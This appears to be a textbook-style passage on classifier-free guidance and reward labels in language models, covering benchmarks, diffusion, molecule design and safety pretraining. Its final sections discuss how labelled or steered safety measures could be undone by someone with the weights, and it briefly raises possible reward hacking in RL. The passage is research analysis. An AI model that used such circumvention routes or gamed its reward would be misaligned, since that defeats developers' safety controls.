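Most language models need no condition dropout, because they can already continue a text whose prompt is missing. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) used this ability to guide existing models towards their prompts. For the negative branch, they removed all of the prompt except its last token. The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

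| Benchmark | w = 1 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3 | 75.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 56.0 | 52.7 |

On LAMBADA, the guided model beat unguided PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and scored 77.9. The results may be mixed because LAMBADA's answers depend on the passage, while TriviaQA tests memorised facts, which attention to the prompt can't supply. On arithmetic problems that required written reasoning, weak guidance raised both accuracy and the share of replies with a readable answer. Strong guidance kept the answers readable but made more of them wrong.

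Guidance doubles the computation per token. Sanchez and colleagues argue that a guided model performs about as well as an unguided one of twice the size, so the two use roughly equal computation and the smaller model needs less memory. Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that few large language models use guidance when generating text, and it applies guidance in reinforcement learning instead.

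The method also extends to several conditions. *Joint Language Modeling for In-the-Wild Speech-Scene Generation with Distinct Token Representations* (2026) generates recordings of speech with background sound, one audio token at a time. During training, it drops the spoken words and the scene description independently. At each generation step, the model runs once with both conditions, once without the words and once without the scene. A user can therefore strengthen either condition separately, trading clearer speech against a better match with the scene.

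### Tilting each token or the whole text

Guiding every token doesn't give the tilted distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model writes two-word replies that start with "Good" or "Fine" equally often. After "Good", it writes "idea" or "grief" equally often. Raters label "Good idea" as "high" 90% of the time and "Good grief" as "high" 10% of the time. After "Fine", the model always writes "then", and raters label "Fine then" as "high" half the time.

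| Reply | Share without the label | w = 1 | Each token guided, w = 2 | Whole text tilted, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Good grief | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fine then | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A reply has a 50% chance of being "high" after either first word, so conditioning on "high" doesn't change the first word's probabilities, and neither does guidance at any strength. After "Good", guidance selects "idea" almost every time, but by then the first word is already fixed. As w grows, the overall chance of "high" can't pass 0.70 with token guidance, but approaches 0.90 with the whole-text tilt.

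Sanchez and colleagues treat the two distributions as proportional, but their derivation leaves out the constant that normalises each step. This constant depends on the words so far. At w = 2 it is 1.64 after "Good" and 1 after "Fine", so the odds of "Good" over "Fine" are 1.64 times as high under the whole-text tilt as under step-by-step guidance. Image guidance has the same flaw, because it tilts pictures whose outcome is still uncertain.

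### Masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model starts with every position in the text hidden and reveals tokens gradually, in any order. Guidance changes the rate at which each token appears. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) calculated the effect of guidance on texts of one or two tokens, assuming exact networks and vanishingly small steps.

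With one token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. With two, the probability of a text (x₁, x₂) is proportional to

tilted(x₁, x₂) · (1 / c(x₁) + 1 / d(x₂))

Here c(x₁) is the normalising constant for choosing the second token after the first, and d(x₂) is the constant for choosing the first after the second. Left-to-right guidance gives tilted(x₁, x₂) / c(x₁), so the masked model behaves like a mixture of the two writing orders. In the two-word example at w = 2, it produces "Good idea" 56% of the time, compared with 49% for left-to-right guidance and 61% for the tilted distribution. Starting with the second word helps here because "idea" and "grief" differ in quality, while "Good" and "Fine" don't.

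He and colleagues also examined classes that have no complete text in common. The tilt is then the same at every positive w, but guidance can still change the samples if the classes share individual tokens. It makes texts with shared tokens rarer and texts whose tokens belong only to the requested class more common.

Stronger guidance also makes the sampler reveal its tokens much more abruptly. In tests with 50 sampling steps, the results matched the theory at low guidance strengths but not at high ones, and He and colleagues suspect the steps were too coarse to follow the sudden change.

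Diffusion language models also need a negative branch for guidance, but ordinary pretraining text seldom comes in prompt-response pairs. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses random tokens in place of the prompt and reports that guidance improved the model on several data sets. Guidance may not be needed throughout sampling. In one keyword task in *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), 17 of 200 prompts still depended on guidance at the last point tested under the weakest guidance setting, compared with 4 under the strongest.

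### Guidance for a reward chosen at test time

A model conditioned on a single reward has to be retrained for a new one. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) wanted to let users supply a new reward function without retraining. They describe each output by an attribute vector y, such as a molecule's weight, solubility and number of rings, and train a model to generate outputs with given attributes. The reward r(y) can be any function of those attributes.

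At test time, the program draws n attribute vectors from real examples and calculates the reward of each. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a weight A(y). The guided probabilities are

log q(token) = log p(token) + (γ / n) · Σ A(y) · [log p(token | y) − log p(token)] + constant

where every probability also depends on the tokens so far, and γ sets the strength. Because the weights add up to zero, the log p(token) terms inside the sum cancel. Attribute vectors with above-average rewards attract the output, and those with below-average rewards act as negative branches. A chemist who changes the reward function changes only the weights.

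With a conditional model, by contrast, the user must specify the attribute values to aim for. A user may know how much solubility to give up for lower toxicity without knowing which combinations of the two a real molecule can have.

The method, RCFG, approximates a tilt by the Q function, which is the expected reward of the finished output if the model adds a particular token now and then continues as usual. By Bayes' rule,

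Q(token) = Σ r(y) · p(y) · p(token | y) / p(token)

where p(y) is the chance that the current text will end with attributes y. Each ratio is a guidance term, so a conditional model already contains what is needed to calculate Q, and nobody has to train a separate value function. CFGRL, the robot method that conditions on a yes-or-no label, is the simplest case.

RCFG draws attribute vectors from the training data instead of predicting which ones are still possible given the current text. It also averages the logarithms of the ratios, whereas the exact formula takes the logarithm of their average. Suppose two outcomes are equally good and equally likely, and a token makes the first 1.9 times as likely and the second a tenth as likely. The expected reward stays the same, but the average logarithm is −0.83, so RCFG makes the token less than half as likely.

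Peysakhovich and Berman justify the second shortcut by proving that the average logarithm is a lower bound. The proof needs positive weights that add up to one, but the standardised weights used in the experiments add up to zero, and some are negative. The link to Q therefore motivates the experimental version but is not guaranteed to hold for it. Even an exact Q function would rate "Good" and "Fine" equally in the two-word example, because it is calculated as if the unguided model will write the rest.

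### Molecules

Peysakhovich and Berman tested RCFG on molecules written as strings of characters. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on about 10 billion tokens of molecules and their properties. They used software to calculate 25 properties from each molecule's structure, and hid a random selection of these in most training examples. The trained model produced valid molecules more than 99% of the time, and these had over 95% of the requested properties on average.

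The team asked the language model Claude Opus for 50 reward functions and chose 24 that seemed reasonable. Each function depends on one to four properties, and one function is a profile for drugs that reach the brain. The team scaled rewards so that 0 is the unguided model's average and 1 is the reward of the best attribute vector they found by inspection. The table compares RCFG with asking the model directly for that vector and with reinforcement learning (RL), which trained a separate model for each reward.

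| Method | Mean reward | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the best attribute vector | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| RCFG, 2 sampled vectors | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| RCFG, 8 sampled vectors | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| RCFG, 64 sampled vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RL, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| RL, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RL, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |

With 64 vectors, RCFG came close to the median of the longest RL runs, even though the team tuned RL separately for each reward and used one setting for RCFG throughout. RCFG also kept the molecules varied. But 64 vectors require 65 network evaluations per token, so RL takes less compute per molecule once the reward is fixed, and RCFG suits rewards that change often.

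RL's higher mean comes largely from two rewards, on which it scored 2.84 and 2.10 by making valid molecules unlike any in the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman leave open whether this is reward hacking or real optimisation. All the rewards were calculated from the molecules' structures, so laboratory tests might give different results.

Asking for the best vector worked better than RCFG on average, as expected when the user knows the right target. It failed when the target combined properties that seldom occur together. On a reward for being drug-like but not too soluble in fat, it scored −0.14, worse than the unguided model, while RCFG and RL both scored 0.59. On a reward that balanced solubility against permeability, RL scored 0.04, RCFG 0.39, and asking for the best vector 0.60.

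RCFG can also give RL a better starting point. For 50 steps, the model generated molecules and learned to match RCFG's probabilities at every token, using 8 sampled vectors. Ordinary RL then improved the model much faster than it did without this warm start. The best of four samples also kept improving, so RL did more than make the model's existing best answers more frequent.

Longer training to imitate RCFG brought little further improvement and eventually diverged. Repeating this imitation step between rounds of RL was also unstable, probably because the conditional model no longer matched the molecules the improved model was generating. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules because the attributes in common language-model data sets seldom conflict, so the experiments don't show how well RCFG would work for written text.

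### Reward labels in text

Earlier work on text mostly used reward labels without guidance. *Quark*, by Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), starts with an existing language model and repeats three steps. The model generates texts, a program sorts them by reward into equal-sized groups, and the model trains on each text with a token in front that gives its group's rank. A penalty keeps the model close to the original. Unlike the Decision Transformer, which learns from a fixed dataset, Quark keeps adding texts that the model generated when given the token for the highest reward.

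Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic, sorting its texts into five groups by their ratings from Google's Perspective API. When they generated 25 texts per prompt, at least one was toxic for 52% of prompts with the original model, 4.4% after PPO and 3.5% after Quark. Human raters saw less difference between PPO and Quark, picking each one's text as the less toxic in 12% of comparisons.

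Training only on the best group lowered toxicity further but made the writing much more repetitive, so the lower-rated texts were still useful as training data.

SteerLM, introduced in 2023, replaced the single reward with several attributes such as helpfulness. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, one model rates existing responses on each attribute, and a second model learns to write responses conditioned on those ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this training does not ensure that responses match the requested ratings. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses and trains the model towards the distribution implied by Bayes' rule and a reward model.

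Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, put several rewards in the prompt and convert a user's preferences into a target for each. They report using about 10% of the GPU hours that a multi-objective reinforcement learning method needs. Peysakhovich and Berman note that the method still relies on a single target, which can fall where training data are scarce.

### Labels from the start of training

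Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved the labels into pretraining, when a model learns from raw text. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code according to an automatic rating, then conditioned on the "good" marker when sampling. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Filtering out low-rated documents was the strongest alternative and beat markers at producing code that followed a style guide. On the other two tasks, avoiding toxicity and avoiding personal information, markers gave a better balance between clean output and general ability, or an equally defensible one. Reward-weighted training again did poorly.

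Using markers from the start of training also helped. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. An automated attacker needed ten rounds of searching for prompts to make a model trained with markers throughout leak as much as a model with late markers leaked after one round.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a different kind of label. They inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, filling 5% of the positions. During generation, the program uses the model to predict how likely the tag is to follow each candidate continuation. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

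They combined the tags with other changes to the data. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless arithmetic, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6 |
| Also examples of refusals | 25.1 |
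| Also moral education | 20.0 |
| Also warning tags and tag-based sampling | 8.4 |

Adding tags only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags must be present from the start, but the fine-tuned model had also learned from ordinary web text, so part of the gap probably comes from the rewritten data and refusals.

*Steerable by Design*, by Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), extends the "good" and "bad" markers to 844 features of the coming text. The features come from patterns in another language model's internal signals. A separate encoder processes them, and the part of the network that generates text can use the encoder's output but can't change it.

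The separation exists because an ordinary model infers from the text so far what kind of document it is producing. A few hostile sentences can shift that inference and give their writer influence over the output. Castillo and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model resisted attacks through the text much better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had competitive steering, and used less than 5% of the training tokens.

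### Recognising bad text and being able to write it

Labelled training keeps bad text in the data, and developers disagree about whether that makes a model safer. Those in favour argue that a model can't avoid what it has never learned to recognise. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% in the table above supports this, as does *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which uses preference training during pretraining instead of labels and warns that a model trained on filtered data may be unable to handle unsafe inputs.

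Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea by adding posts from 4chan, an abusive web forum, to clean pretraining data. They then steered some of the models by shifting their internal signals away from a direction associated with toxicity. They also tested a model whose pretraining posts each began with a label marking the post as toxic or non-toxic. Lower is better in every column, and a model with a lower language loss predicts ordinary text better.

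| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Language loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Toxicity statements | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The 4chan posts made toxicity easier to remove, and the steered model was less toxic than the one trained with statements. Above 10%, the benefit shrank. But without steering, the same model was the most toxic, so its safety depends on steering, which someone could switch off.

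Training with reward labels preserves the overall distribution of the data, so any text that becomes less likely under one label must become more likely under the other. If 5% of sentences are toxic and the labels are exact, a perfect model given the "bad" label writes a toxic sentence every time, compared with one time in twenty for a model without labels. Guidance could push the output further toward "bad" by using "good" as the negative branch.

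Quark's results confirm that the behaviour remains. Toxicity fell under all five reward tokens during training, but at every stage it was higher under the worst token than under the best. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the low-reward tokens before releasing a model, which they expect to reduce bad behaviour but not eliminate it. The rest of the network stays intact, so someone with the weights could probably train a replacement token. They could also reverse Maini and colleagues' rule by keeping the continuations most likely to produce the warning tag.

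Attackers who can't change the label can still attack through the prompt. In the tests by Korbak and colleagues, the labelled models became steadily worse over ten rounds of attack, with no sign of levelling off. An attack used by Li and colleagues, which needs access to the weights, succeeded on 80% of requests against the clean model and 82% against the one trained on 4chan. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but raised the 4chan-trained model's language loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

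How much the retained ability matters depends on who controls the label and what the bad text contains. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the label, and a separate channel like the one in *Steerable by Design* makes the label harder to override through the prompt. Once the weights are public, anyone can set the label to any value. A model that can write insults adds little danger because insults are easy to find elsewhere, but instructions for making a weapon could be harmful if even one user recovers them. For knowledge of that kind, Castillo and colleagues point to O'Brien and colleagues, who removed it from the pretraining data to make models harder to misuse through fine-tuning.
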